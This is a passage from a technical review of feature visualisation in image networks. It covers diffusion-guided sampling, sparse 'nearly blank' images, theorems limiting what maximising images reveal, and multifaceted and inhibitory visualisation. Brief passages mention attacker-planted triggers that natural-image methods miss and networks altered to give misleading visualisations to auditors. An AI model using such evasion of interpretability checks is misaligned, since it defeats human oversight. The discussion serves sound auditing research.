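| Keep only images at 5 or above | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.30 |
| Reweight all images, β = 0.48 | 29% | 32% | 39% | 1.51 |

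The cut-off mostly selects images that barely exceed it, which Zhou and colleagues see as a bias in dataset search. Reweighting includes far more of the images that activate the feature most strongly and still stays closer to the natural distribution. As a side effect, 29 per cent of its images do not activate the feature at all. The principle guarantees only the average activation, so a researcher who looks at a few samples should also check the activation of each.

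Zhou and colleagues draw samples with a method called EnergyDPS. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise step by step.

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture behind the noisy one.
3. Feed the estimate to the network under study and read off the feature's activation.
4. Work out how the activation would change if the noisy picture changed.
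5. Take the diffusion model's normal denoising step, then push the picture in the direction that raises the activation, in proportion to β.
6. Return to step 2 until the noise is gone.

The push in step 5 is ordinary gradient ascent. The diffusion model replaces the regularisers, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this is more honest, because every regulariser already contains an assumption about natural images. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x))exp(−λR(x)), so using a total-variation penalty amounts to assuming that smoother images are more natural.

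They also object to looking for the most probable image at all. Suppose all 150,528 values of an image vary independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image is plain grey, yet practically every image drawn from this distribution is static, at a distance of about 388 from plain grey. The most probable image can therefore be quite unlike typical images, even if the assumptions about natural images are perfect.

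The team tried EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, using features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in a middle layer. They tuned each method so that the activations were close to those of the four best photographs in ImageNet. For 100 randomly chosen features, the results were:

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
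| Image quality, QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Image quality, NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human raters, 1 to 4 | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |

DiffExplainer also uses a diffusion model, but steers it by adjusting a text prompt. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The four human raters saw four images at a time, without knowing which method had produced them, and judged how clearly the images shared a concept. Two AI systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also ranked EnergyDPS first, and descriptions of its images varied least between raters.

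Zhou and colleagues measure faithfulness by activation, and they matched the activations, so their results show an improvement only in interpretability, by which they mean closeness to natural images. Raters who all write "wings" could still have named the wrong concept. To find out, someone would have to check that new photographs of wings excite the feature and that similar photographs without wings do not.

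### Nearly blank images

The methods above try to keep an image natural. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for the emptiest image that a network would match with a given target. The search started from a white canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. In each of 50,000 attempts per target, the program picked one colour value of one pixel that it had not yet changed, replaced it with a random value and kept the change only if the similarity to the target rose. The method needed no gradients.

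The score was the cosine similarity between the network's final output for the image and a target vector. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the target was the vector for a caption such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". For DINOv3, it was the average output for 50 photographs of a class.

The finished images are white with scattered coloured dots. On OpenCLIP, the program changed only 0.29 per cent of the values, yet the average similarity to the caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. The intended caption ranked first among 1,000 in 94 per cent of cases. On DINOv3, the median similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for photographs, and the right class ranked first in 86 per cent of cases. Images with the same number of randomly placed dots did no better than chance.

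This matters for any test that uses only the end of a network. At DINOv3's final output, a typical image of dots is as close to the average spaniel as a typical photograph of a spaniel is. The clusters of dog breeds in *VITAL* come from a comparison at a similar depth, so they cannot show that the earlier layers processed the images like natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues therefore seem right to insist on comparing every layer.

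Gupta and colleagues argue that the dots and the photographs reach the target by different routes. When they gradually blended an image of dots into a photograph of the class, the similarity usually dropped sharply and recovered only as the photograph took over. But the experiment traced a path through the space of images and did not compare activations inside the network. The drop halfway is also limited evidence, since a blend of two photographs of different spaniels might be hard to recognise too. Comparing the activations for dots and photographs layer by layer would test the claim more directly.

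The images are fragile. On a sample of 64 OpenCLIP targets, the share of images that ranked first fell from 94 to 14 per cent after ordinary JPEG compression, and to 5 per cent after cropping away a tenth of the picture. Only 1.1 per cent of the images made for one version of OpenCLIP succeeded on another with larger patches. Because cropping makes most of these images fail, recipes with random crops and shifts would probably avoid such solutions. That supports using those transformations, but it also means that a finished visualisation does not show that such solutions exist.

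### A photograph would pass

One weakness of using likeness to natural images to measure faithfulness is that a natural image is the easiest way to score well. A randomly chosen photograph of a cat would score about 1 in every layer on Geirhos and colleagues' scale, even though it would also contain background details, such as a sofa or carpet, that activation maximisation is supposed to remove.

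A method has a built-in advantage when the score closely matches its objective. The unregularised search had this advantage when Gathers and colleagues scored it by activation, and a method that copies the internal statistics of photographs has it when scored by distance from photographs. *VITAL* acknowledges that FID is aligned with its objective. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their comparison because such methods would inevitably get better plausibility and FID scores.

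Likeness therefore works better as a condition than as something to maximise. Zhou and colleagues come closest to this by fixing the activation first and then looking for the most natural images that reach it. It makes sense to prefer the more natural of two images that excite a unit equally, but the standard gives no rule for choosing between an image with high activation and low likeness and one with the reverse.

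### Features that natural images would hide

A network may use features that look unnatural. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this limits MACO, and they note that images showing such a feature might score worse on their own metrics. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their diffusion prior may favour natural-looking pictures and miss evidence that the model uses.

How serious this is depends on whether the odd feature appears in photographs. A classifier's reliance on dog leads, as in the earlier example, can show up in natural images. *VITAL* reports a real case in which some of the units that mattered most for "pineapple" in ResNet50 responded to groups of fruit, which the team interprets as a sign of overfitting to the training photographs.

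Natural images do not contain coloured dots on white, so a method that stays close to natural images will practically never produce them, however strongly the network responds to them. The same is true of a trigger that an attacker has planted. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* notes that when the network has also learned many natural features of the class, Prototype Generation would probably need larger batches and careful tuning of its reward for variety to find such triggers reliably.

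Whether that is a fault in the method depends on what the user wants to know. A user who asks how a network classifies holiday photographs loses little if the dots never appear, but they need to be visible if the question is what could make the network fail, and a search with few restrictions is better for that. The case for natural processing assumes that only the first question matters.

### Content that comes from the prior

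The opposite risk is that an image includes content that doesn't affect the unit's activation. A diffusion model trained on many photographs of birds may add the rest of the bird even if the unit responds only to the wing.

Zhou and colleagues published an example of how easily this can happen. They added a second form of guidance to their sampler, towards pictures that CLIP matches with a fixed text prompt, and varied its strength. Across four samples, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41 and the subject of the pictures changed. They use the example to argue against text guidance, but it also shows that very different pictures can excite a feature about equally. We therefore cannot tell from the activation which parts of a picture come from the feature and which come from the prior.

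MACO uses hardly any prior, only the average strength of each frequency, which contains no information about objects such as wings or birds. As a result, its images are less recognisable. Zhou and colleagues use a strong prior but state it openly, and the number β controls how far the feature can move the images away from it.

VITAL avoids generative models, but its reference photographs can also add content. If every photograph of a husky contains snow, matching their activations will put snow in the picture, whether or not the "husky" logit depends on it. Relevance weighting is meant to prevent this, but VITAL mainly uses it for units in the middle of the network, and its effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the relevance scores.

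Editing the finished image would be a more direct check. If the "husky" logit falls sharply when the snow is painted out, the network was using the snow, but if the logit doesn't change, the snow came from the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues did a similar check with the bird in their captioning example.

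## The view that a maximising image cannot show what a unit does

A visualisation that met both standards discussed so far would activate its unit at least as strongly as any other image, and the network would process it like a photograph. It would still show the unit's activation for only one of all possible images. Geirhos and colleagues argue that knowing where a function peaks reveals very little about the rest of it.

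### Two functions with the same peak

Imagine a unit that takes in a single number x between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of one pixel. Here are two ways it might respond:

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = x²⁰

Both functions peak at x = 1 with a value of 1, so activation maximisation would produce the same white pixel and the same activation for both. At x = 0.5, however, f gives 0.5 and g gives about 0.000001. f responds in proportion to brightness, while g stays close to zero until the pixel is nearly white.

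Adding the minimum doesn't help, because both functions have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0. The user also can't tell whether a new input will produce a high or a low activation. The function g only reaches 0.5 at a brightness of about 0.966, so between 0.5 and 0.966, f is closer to its maximum and g to its minimum. At a brightness of 0.8, for example, f gives 0.8 and g gives 0.01, so a guess of "high" would be right only for f.

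### What the theorems cover

Geirhos and colleagues turn this idea into theorems. They treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and assume the activation also lies between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with the two activation values, and may use any rule to predict the activation for every other image.

One rule always works to some extent. If the user guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations for every image, the error is never more than half the range. The main theorem states that for many kinds of function, including neural networks, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. The proof uses a pair of functions like these:

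f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

The function f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The function f₂ climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Any rule that predicts the value at x = 0.5 from the minimum and maximum alone must make the same prediction for both. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both functions, and a prediction of 0.9 is wrong by 0.9 for f₁.

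Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help, since a network with one or two hidden neurons can compute either formula exactly. Geirhos and colleagues also construct training data for which each function is the best possible fit, so knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either. The table gives their results for different assumptions about the function.

| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its value, exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to its maximum or minimum? |
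|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
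| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity is a strong assumption, but it allows functions as different as x and x²⁰. Between 0 and 1, they differ most at x ≈ 0.85, where the gap is 0.81, so any rule that predicts the same value for both at that point is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

A limit on how fast the function changes is more useful. Suppose the activation changes by at most L times the change in x, and rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If L = 1, the function must be f(x) = x, so the user can predict every value. If L = 1.5, the value at x = 0.3 is at most 0.45, which is closer to the minimum than to the maximum, but the value at x = 0.5 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Once L reaches 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible again.

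Activations in image classifiers probably change much faster than L = 2 would allow. With L = 2, changing every pixel by 0.01 could move an activation by at most 2 per cent of its range, but Zhu and Cangelosi made ResNet50V2 classify a ladybird as a monarch butterfly with changes no larger than 0.01.

The result for weighted sums is perhaps the most surprising, because a weighted sum is about the simplest thing a neuron can compute. Take two units that each look at two pixels:

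0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂  and  0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both units are least active when the two pixels are black and most active when both are white. When only x₁ is white, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1. If pixel values have fixed limits, each pixel in the maximising image is at one limit or the other, depending on the sign of its weight, so the image shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could help here. Under Erhan and colleagues' fixed norm, the best image for a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels is a scaled copy of the weights. With a norm of 1, the best image for the unit 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ has pixel values of about 0.99 and 0.11, which show that x₁ matters nine times as much as x₂. Its activation is 0.91, compared with 1 for the all-white image. The image with the lower activation is therefore the better guide to this unit's behaviour,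 which counts against the view that more activation means more faithfulness. However, units deep in a network are not weighted sums of pixels, so the same limit would not solve the problem for them.

Similar theorems exist for methods that explain a model's output for one input at a time. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions down to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. If the user knows only that a function is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the function's gradients and curvature are small.

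These results cover only tabular data, but one of the proposed remedies might also apply to feature visualisation. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could provide explanations that hold for a whole region around an input. For a visualisation, that might mean reporting how the activation varies as the image changes.

### What the proofs leave open

A "No" in the table means that, for any rule a user adopts for predicting a unit from its visualisation, almost every function has a counterpart of the same kind, with the same visualisation, that the rule gets wrong. A user may still predict some units correctly, so the theorems are compatible with experiments in which people predict activations better than chance. The units in those experiments may have suited the rules people used. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance whether a unit will suit a given rule.

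The proofs also cover the worst case, showing that some neural networks compute functions that defeat feature visualisation, but not how often training on photographs produces them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to produce, but leave open how often this happens. This is a serious gap because researchers apply feature visualisation to trained networks.

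The standard for success is also strict, because a rule fails if it is badly wrong about a single input, and the inputs include every possible pattern of static. A rule could predict a unit's activation well for every photograph and still fail. Geirhos and colleagues say they could prove the same results for averaged errors, with constants that depend on the number of input values. But almost all possible images are static, so the average would mostly reflect errors on static.

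The team tested one consequence of the theory on a real network. If simple functions are easier to understand from their peaks, people should find units that behave more linearly easier to interpret. For each of 84 units in InceptionV1, the team started from the 20 photographs that activated it most, ran 512 steps of optimisation and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which would be zero for a perfectly linear unit.

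Units whose gradient turned less at the very start of the search tended to have better interpretability scores in an earlier study with human participants (rank correlation −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect relationship). The link weakened when the team included later steps. Another measure, based on how far the search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Because it depends on which steps and which measure they use, it supports the theory only slightly.

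### Units that respond to several kinds of image

The theorems assume that the user finds the true maximum, whereas a real search may end at any of several local maxima. In an image classifier, the "grocery store" unit has to respond to rows of fruit, a cashier at a till and a shop front seen from a car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call these the unit's facets. They suspected that ordinary searches often produce muddled pictures because different areas of the image develop towards different facets.

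Their solution is to choose the starting image more carefully. For a class in CaffeNet, it works as follows.

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each one produces in the last hidden layer.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together on a map.
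3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which finds ten centres and assigns each photograph to the nearest one.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs closest to the centre, pixel by pixel. The result is a blurry picture.
5. Run activation maximisation from each blurry picture instead of from noise.

For a hidden-layer unit, the photographs are the 1,000 of 50,000 that activate it most. All ten searches use the same objective and regularisers and differ only in the starting image.

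The searches for "bell pepper" produced images that included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Some searches for "movie theater" produced rows of seats, and others produced the outside of the building. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, but the images became increasingly varied from the third layer onwards.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much the starting image matters. They picked two photographs from different clusters, made eight blends running gradually from one to the other, and started a search from each blend. The finished pictures usually resembled one facet or the other rather than a mixture. For ostriches, the search produced either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on grass. A small change in the starting image can therefore change which facet a viewer sees.

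However, the starting image does not always determine the result. When the search started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper or one cut open, it produced what looked like a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the network never learned to associate the stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so common that the search reaches them from many different starting images.

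Some units in the two hidden layers just before the output behaved differently. Photographs that strongly activated one of them showed turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Yet the search produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from an average of faces or cars. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the unit responds to each of these things separately or to something they share, such as a round outline.

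Agreement between searches from different random starts, which Erhan and colleagues found for most searches, is weaker evidence than it might seem that each unit responds to only one thing. The turtle picture appeared from very different starting images even though the unit also responds to trucks. The agreement may only mean that one maximum is easy to reach.

Searches can also diverge when they start from exactly the same image. In their work on the brain encoder TRIBE v2, Bladon and Bent found that tiny differences in the graphics processor's low-precision arithmetic sent identical searches along different paths. The resulting images for the face area differed in detail but still looked like faces.

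Multifaceted visualisation has its own weakness, because the average of 15 photographs it starts from already contains information about the facet. If the search starts from a blurry brown surface and ends with a milk can on a table, the table may come more from the photographs than from the unit. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, since the search for the "ostrich" unit still produced ostriches when they started it from an average of wild dogs, cows and giraffes.

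They also chose the number of clusters and many of the published examples by hand. The method can only find facets that appear in the photographs, and even a complete set would not show how the unit responds to everything in between.

### What suppresses a unit

A maximising image also leaves out anything that lowers the unit's activation, because the search removes it. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a banana unit that should not respond to the bill of a duck, which is also yellow and curved. An invented formula shows how a network might achieve this:

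a = max(0, 2 × curve − 3 × eye)

Here "curve" and "eye" are the activations of earlier units that respond to yellow curves and to eyes. The maximising image contains strong yellow curves and no eyes. A simpler unit without the "eye" term could have exactly the same maximising image, so nobody could use that image to predict how the two units differ. For example, if "curve" is 5 and "eye" is 4 for a photograph of a duck, the simpler unit has an activation of 10 and the banana unit has an activation of 0.

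Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, describe a unit like this as encoding the absence of a concept, which means adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. They suggest that researchers also search for images that minimise the activation, measured before negative values become zero.

Hesse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network that they built by hand to recognise movement from left to right. One of its outputs takes the evidence for that movement and subtracts the evidence for movement in the opposite direction. The inputs with the highest activation show only movement from left to right, so they don't reveal the subtraction. Minimising the activation reveals the opposite movement. They know this is correct because they designed the network, but it is far simpler than an image classifier.

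Hamblin and colleagues have two doubts about minimising images. One is that the next operation usually turns every negative value into zero, so −2 and −200 have the same effect on the rest of the network. An image that lowers the value to −200 therefore shows something extreme that makes no further difference. This doubt does not apply to logits, since a lower logit always means a lower probability for the class.

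The images that most inhibit a unit also often seem unrelated to the ones that excite it. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the two are close to opposites, such as orange above black and black above orange. In later layers, the pairing looks arbitrary, and 48 participants found it harder to pick out the inhibiting image there than in the first layer.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for photographs that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call maximally tense images. They give each unit i in an earlier layer a contribution to the feature's activation a,

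Sᵢ = hᵢ × ∂a/∂hᵢ

which is the unit's own activation multiplied by the rate at which a rises with it. Adding up the positive contributions gives E⁺, and adding up the sizes of the negative ones gives E⁻. The feature's activation should then be roughly E⁺ − E⁻. For 20 randomly chosen logits, this total matched the real value almost perfectly when the team measured it through most layers. The match was poor when they measured it at the pixels, and it weakened in networks with batch normalisation, an operation that rescales activations.

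A photograph of a blank wall might have no excitation (E⁺ = 0) and no inhibition (E⁻ = 0), while a tense photograph has E⁺ = 11 and E⁻ = 12. The feature is inactive for both, but without the inhibition, only the tense photograph would activate it. Among photographs whose total is slightly below zero, the team selects those with the largest contributions.

The positive contributions form one direction vector in the earlier layer, and the negative contributions form another. Activation maximisation then makes a separate image for each vector, using the combined dot-product and cosine objective described earlier. The first image exaggerates what excites the feature in that photograph, and the second exaggerates what inhibits it.

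The team studied a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to curves with a particular orientation and is inhibited by curves with the opposite orientation. In some tense images, an exciting curve and an inhibiting one appear in different places, which is easy to understand. In others, both effects come from the same spot, and a map of important regions marks that spot without explaining the conflict. The separate images are meant for these cases.

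The method works less well in deeper layers because of superposition, the overlap between the directions of different features. Hamblin and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each number contributed only to its own output, but with fewer neurons, a number often made large positive and negative contributions to the other numbers' outputs, and these contributions largely cancelled out.

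Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1. The photographs that most activated each of 20 units were nearly all different, but in the deeper layers the same photographs, including dogs' faces, birds and emergency vehicles, produced large contributions for many features at once. A tense photograph from a deep layer may therefore reveal nothing about what suppresses a particular feature. Hamblin and colleagues think a clear account of inhibition will require better ways of separating overlapping features.

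### Images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that the images were never meant to be enough on their own. Some statements that Geirhos and colleagues collected from earlier papers support this. Erhan and colleagues hoped in 2009 that a maximising pattern could be a good "first-order representation" of what a unit does, and Olah and colleagues wrote that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. On this view, a researcher uses an image to form a hypothesis, such as "this unit responds to fur", and then checks it with natural exemplars and other tests. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend this use.

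This is a good answer to much of what the theorems establish, because they limit what someone can deduce from the two extremes alone. A researcher who also measures the unit's activation on new images has more evidence. For example, a single measurement at x = 0.5 distinguishes x from x²⁰.

More measurements do not restore the guarantee, however. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near them, so the argument also applies to natural exemplars. But researchers in most sciences have to work without such guarantees. If a hypothesis correctly predicts a unit's activation for a few thousand varied photographs, that is good evidence about how the unit responds to similar photographs, regardless of how it responds to static.

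The reply is less convincing for facets and suppression, because the image influences which tests a researcher thinks of running. Someone who sees yellow curves in the picture for the banana unit might test it with bananas, lemons and a crescent moon. All the results could fit the hypothesis, and the researcher would never find out about the eyes. Natural exemplars would not help much, since they also come from the top of the unit's range and contain few ducks.

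The tests therefore need to include images chosen without looking at the visualisation, such as random photographs from the whole range of activations. Photographs that produce a surprisingly low activation are especially useful for finding what suppresses a unit. Independent tests matter even more to an outside auditor, because someone who controls a network can alter it to produce misleading visualisations while still behaving normally on ordinary images.

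## Whether more optimisation steps make the image more faithful

The image researchers publish depends partly on when they stop the optimisation. More steps usually raise the activation until it levels off, so by that measure they mostly make the image more faithful. Whether the network processes later images more like photographs depends on the regularisers, and most of the evidence concerns only how the images look. There is hardly any evidence on whether later images help people predict activations.

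### Before, at and after the plateau

Activation usually rises steeply over the early steps and then plateaus. During the rise, each step strengthens the patterns that raise the activation fastest. Stopping then can leave out patterns that matter for the unit's activation but grow slowly. In a search over scaled Fourier coefficients, these are mostly fine details, because the factor s(f)² shrinks every update to them.

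The activation curve flattens while the image is still changing. Near a smooth peak, the shortfall in activation is proportional to the square of the image's distance from the peak. If each step shortens that distance by 10 per cent, the shortfall drops to 1 per cent of its original size after 22 steps, but the distance takes 44 steps to do the same.

If plain gradient ascent reaches the exact peak, the gradient is zero and further steps change nothing. Random transformations prevent this, because every step follows the gradient for a different version of the image. Take a single pixel value x, and suppose that a random shift makes the best value 1 half of the time and −1 the other half:

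a(τ(x)) = −½(x − τ)², where τ is 1 or −1

The average over both shifts peaks at x = 0, but each step uses a single random shift, whose peak is elsewhere. With a step size of 0.1, x therefore keeps fluctuating around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers this to 0.07, and averaging 32 random shifts at every step, with the original step size, lowers it to 0.04. The search would settle only if the step size shrank towards zero.

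Adam can make the image wander more in parts that hardly affect the unit. It divides each gradient by that gradient's usual size, so even weak random gradients produce sizeable moves. With a learning rate of 0.05, a variable whose gradient is pure noise drifts by about 0.05√n in n steps, which is 0.8 after 256 steps and 2.5 after 2,560. Steps after the plateau can therefore add meaningless detail without changing the activation much.

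### A toy unit

An invented unit shows how the content of an image can change while its activation only rises:

a = u − u²/2 + 0.1v

Here u is the strength of a natural feature, such as the outline of a beak, and v is the strength of an unnatural one, such as a fine grain that photographs never contain. Increasing u raises the objective only until u reaches 1, while increasing v always raises it a little.

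The gradients are ∂a/∂u = 1 − u and ∂a/∂v = 0.1. Starting from u = v = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent reaches u = 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v = 0.01t after t steps. The photograph that activates this unit most has u = 1 and v = 0, and the last column gives the image's distance from it.

| Steps | u | v | Activation | Share of activation from v | Distance from best photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
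| 20 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 4% | 0.23 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.70 | 29% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 20 | 2.50 | 80% | 20 |

The image is closest to the best photograph after 19 steps. It then moves away, even though the activation keeps rising. Early stopping (ending the search while the activation is still rising) would show more accurately how this unit responds to photographs.

Waiting for the activation to plateau would not help. By IntActEval's 0.1 per cent rule, the toy unit's activation levels off only after 500 steps, and by then the grain supplies half of it.

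The late image correctly shows that the unit responds to grain without limit. But the early image is more useful for predicting the unit's activation on photographs, because someone using the late image would look for grain and overlook the beak.

The same arithmetic covers the opposite case, where v is the natural feature, perhaps the fine texture of feathers, and u is an unnatural pattern that grows fast. The natural feature then supplies 4 per cent of the activation after 20 steps and 80 per cent after 2,000, so stopping at 20 steps is too early. The activation curve is identical in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to tell which one applies.

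A regulariser can replace early stopping. If v is again the grain, subtracting a penalty of ¼v² from the objective makes v settle at 0.2, the value it has after 20 steps of the original search, while u still rises to 1. The search can then run for 2,000 or 2 million steps without adding more grain. However, the penalty lowers the final activation from 2.50 to 0.52, and it would also suppress the texture of feathers.

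This is only an illustration. The formula guarantees the drift, and it says nothing about how often real units behave this way.

### Activation

With a small enough step size, plain gradient ascent never lowers the activation. A step size that is too large breaks this guarantee. In the toy unit, with a step size of 2.1, u would end up farther from its best value after every step. Random transformations also weaken the guarantee, because the search then raises the average activation over transformed copies, and the activation of the untransformed image can fall.

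How long the activation keeps rising depends on the optimisation method. *Feature Visualization* found that ordinary gradient ascent was still improving as the number of steps was multiplied. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a thesis on medical and natural images, Carloni (2025) maximised the class outputs of three classifiers, starting from noise of 224 by 224 pixels, and found that the activation had levelled off by 2,000 steps. His method smoothed the image every few steps, shifted it at random and clipped its pixel values to between 0 and 1. Clipping alone gives the activation a finite maximum, so the two results don't contradict each other.

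Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, had an unusual reason to run long searches. They wanted to start from a finished image and work out which direction vector it maximises. The idea is easiest to follow for the dot product h·v, whose gradient is

v₁ ∂h₁/∂x + v₂ ∂h₂/∂x + … + vₙ ∂hₙ/∂x

At a peak, these terms sum to zero. Someone who has the image and the network can therefore estimate the weights by computing every derivative and finding the unit vector v that brings the sum closest to zero. If the optimisation stopped before the peak, the sum is not zero for the true weights, and this method may return the wrong ones.

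For GoogLeNet, they therefore ran 3,000 steps of Adam followed by 500 steps of L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates how the gradient is changing. For two smaller networks, they ran 800 and 300 steps. They used no random transformations.

A test applied the method to 300 directions in a GoogLeNet layer with 512 channels, using the combined dot-product and cosine score with n = 2. The recovered vectors were typically about 10 degrees from the true ones, but the activations that the images produced were about 45 degrees from their targets. Even after 3,500 steps, the images caused a lot of activity in the layer that was unrelated to the direction they were meant to show.

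Reinbold and Westermann also ran another 500 steps of Adam on the finished images with the same targets. The images changed, even though an image at a peak should stay the same. This happened because Adam can leave one peak and end at a completely different one. They explain that Adam relies on running estimates, which have to build up again after a restart. Its first step moves every variable by roughly the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. A researcher who restarts a finished search to improve the image may therefore get a different one.

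Reinbold and Westermann's results on a small DenseNet support the need for convergence, because the method could not recover the direction accurately where the search had failed to find a stable peak. But they did not compare step counts, so we don't know how many of the 3,500 steps their method needed on GoogLeNet. They also warn that the size of the gradient doesn't generally show how far away a peak is. A rule that stops the search once the gradient is small could therefore stop it too early.

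### Likeness to natural images

Noise is unlike a photograph, so an image that starts as noise needs at least some steps before the network can process it like one. If the search starts from a photograph instead, the image is identical to that photograph at step 0, and further steps can only preserve or reduce its likeness to it.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from photographs and exaggerates whatever excites a chosen feature in them. It maximises

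a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the original photograph, h is the list of activations in an earlier layer, and λ sets how strongly the penalty holds the image to the original. Both images undergo the same random transformation τ at each step.

The paper measures likeness much as Geirhos and colleagues do, by correlating the activations of two images in each layer. With λ at 0, the images became less like natural ones and came to resemble ordinary feature visualisations. They had started as photographs, so the optimisation steps must have reduced the likeness. With a moderate λ, the images correlated more closely with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other. A very strong λ gave excellent scores in the early layers but worse ones in the later layers.

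Optimisation can make a synthetic image more like a class than real photographs are, by removing what is peculiar to one photograph. Suppose the activations for each photograph consist of a pattern shared by the whole class plus equally strong variation of its own. The activations for two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while those for an image with only the shared pattern have a correlation of 0.71 with those for each photograph.

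These results suggest that the regulariser matters more than the step count, but the evidence is indirect because *Feature Accentuation* compares values of λ rather than numbers of steps. Its scores do not show when the unregularised images began to drift, or whether stopping early would have had the same effect as a moderate λ.

Keeping the step count low does not by itself make an image faithful. Zhu and Cangelosi's search took only 30 steps to make a network classify a ladybird as a butterfly, so a network can misclassify an image long before a viewer notices any change.

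### What longer searches look like

The most direct comparisons of step counts are based on how the images look, so they concern plausibility, which may or may not correlate with similarity of processing.

The 2017 article opens with a sequence of images showing a visualisation of one GoogLeNet unit developing from random noise. The sequence illustrates that a recognisable pattern takes time to form, but it covers only one unit and includes no scores for the stages. Olah and colleagues add that a long enough search without regularisers tends to show some of what the neuron genuinely detects, although high-frequency patterns still dominate the image. This resembles the toy unit with its labels swapped, where the natural feature appears late.

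Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* that images looked "blown out" and lost their subtle detail after too many steps. They trained a small convolutional network to tell apart two types of white blood cell in fluorescence images of 78 by 78 pixels, then visualised its channels using Fourier coefficients, random transformations and Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. They published the images for four channels of the fourth convolutional layer at increasing step counts, and some images developed faster than others.

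One possible cause is a sigmoid like the one in Lucent. It turns underlying values of 1 and 2 into 0.73 and 0.88, which a viewer can tell apart. If further steps multiply both underlying values by five, the results become 0.993 and almost exactly 1, which look the same. In that case, over-optimisation would mainly ruin the contrast, and the network might still process the image much as before. Webb and colleagues did not measure this, and their sample of four channels from one layer is small.

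They also observed that deeper layers generally needed more steps to reach a similar stage of development. Reinbold and Westermann's longer runs on GoogLeNet loosely fit this observation, although GoogLeNet differs from their smaller networks in more than depth. If the pattern is general and every layer gets the same number of steps, the images for deep layers could look vague partly because their optimisation is less advanced. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the features themselves are abstract.

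Webb and colleagues found the images beyond the sixth layer hard to interpret. They attribute this to the layers encoding the difference between two similar kinds of cell, a difference that may have no form people can recognise. Running more optimisation steps for these layers, and measuring activation at each stage, would help to distinguish this explanation from under-optimisation.

Carloni deliberately optimised far past the plateau, increasing the number of steps fivefold to 10,000. He also made the image about 3.5 times as wide and as high, at 768 by 768 pixels. The resulting Inception-V3 images each showed several versions of an object on a grey background. The "lemon" image had whole lemons and cut slices, some close up and some far away, and the "screw" image had screws seen from above and from both sides.

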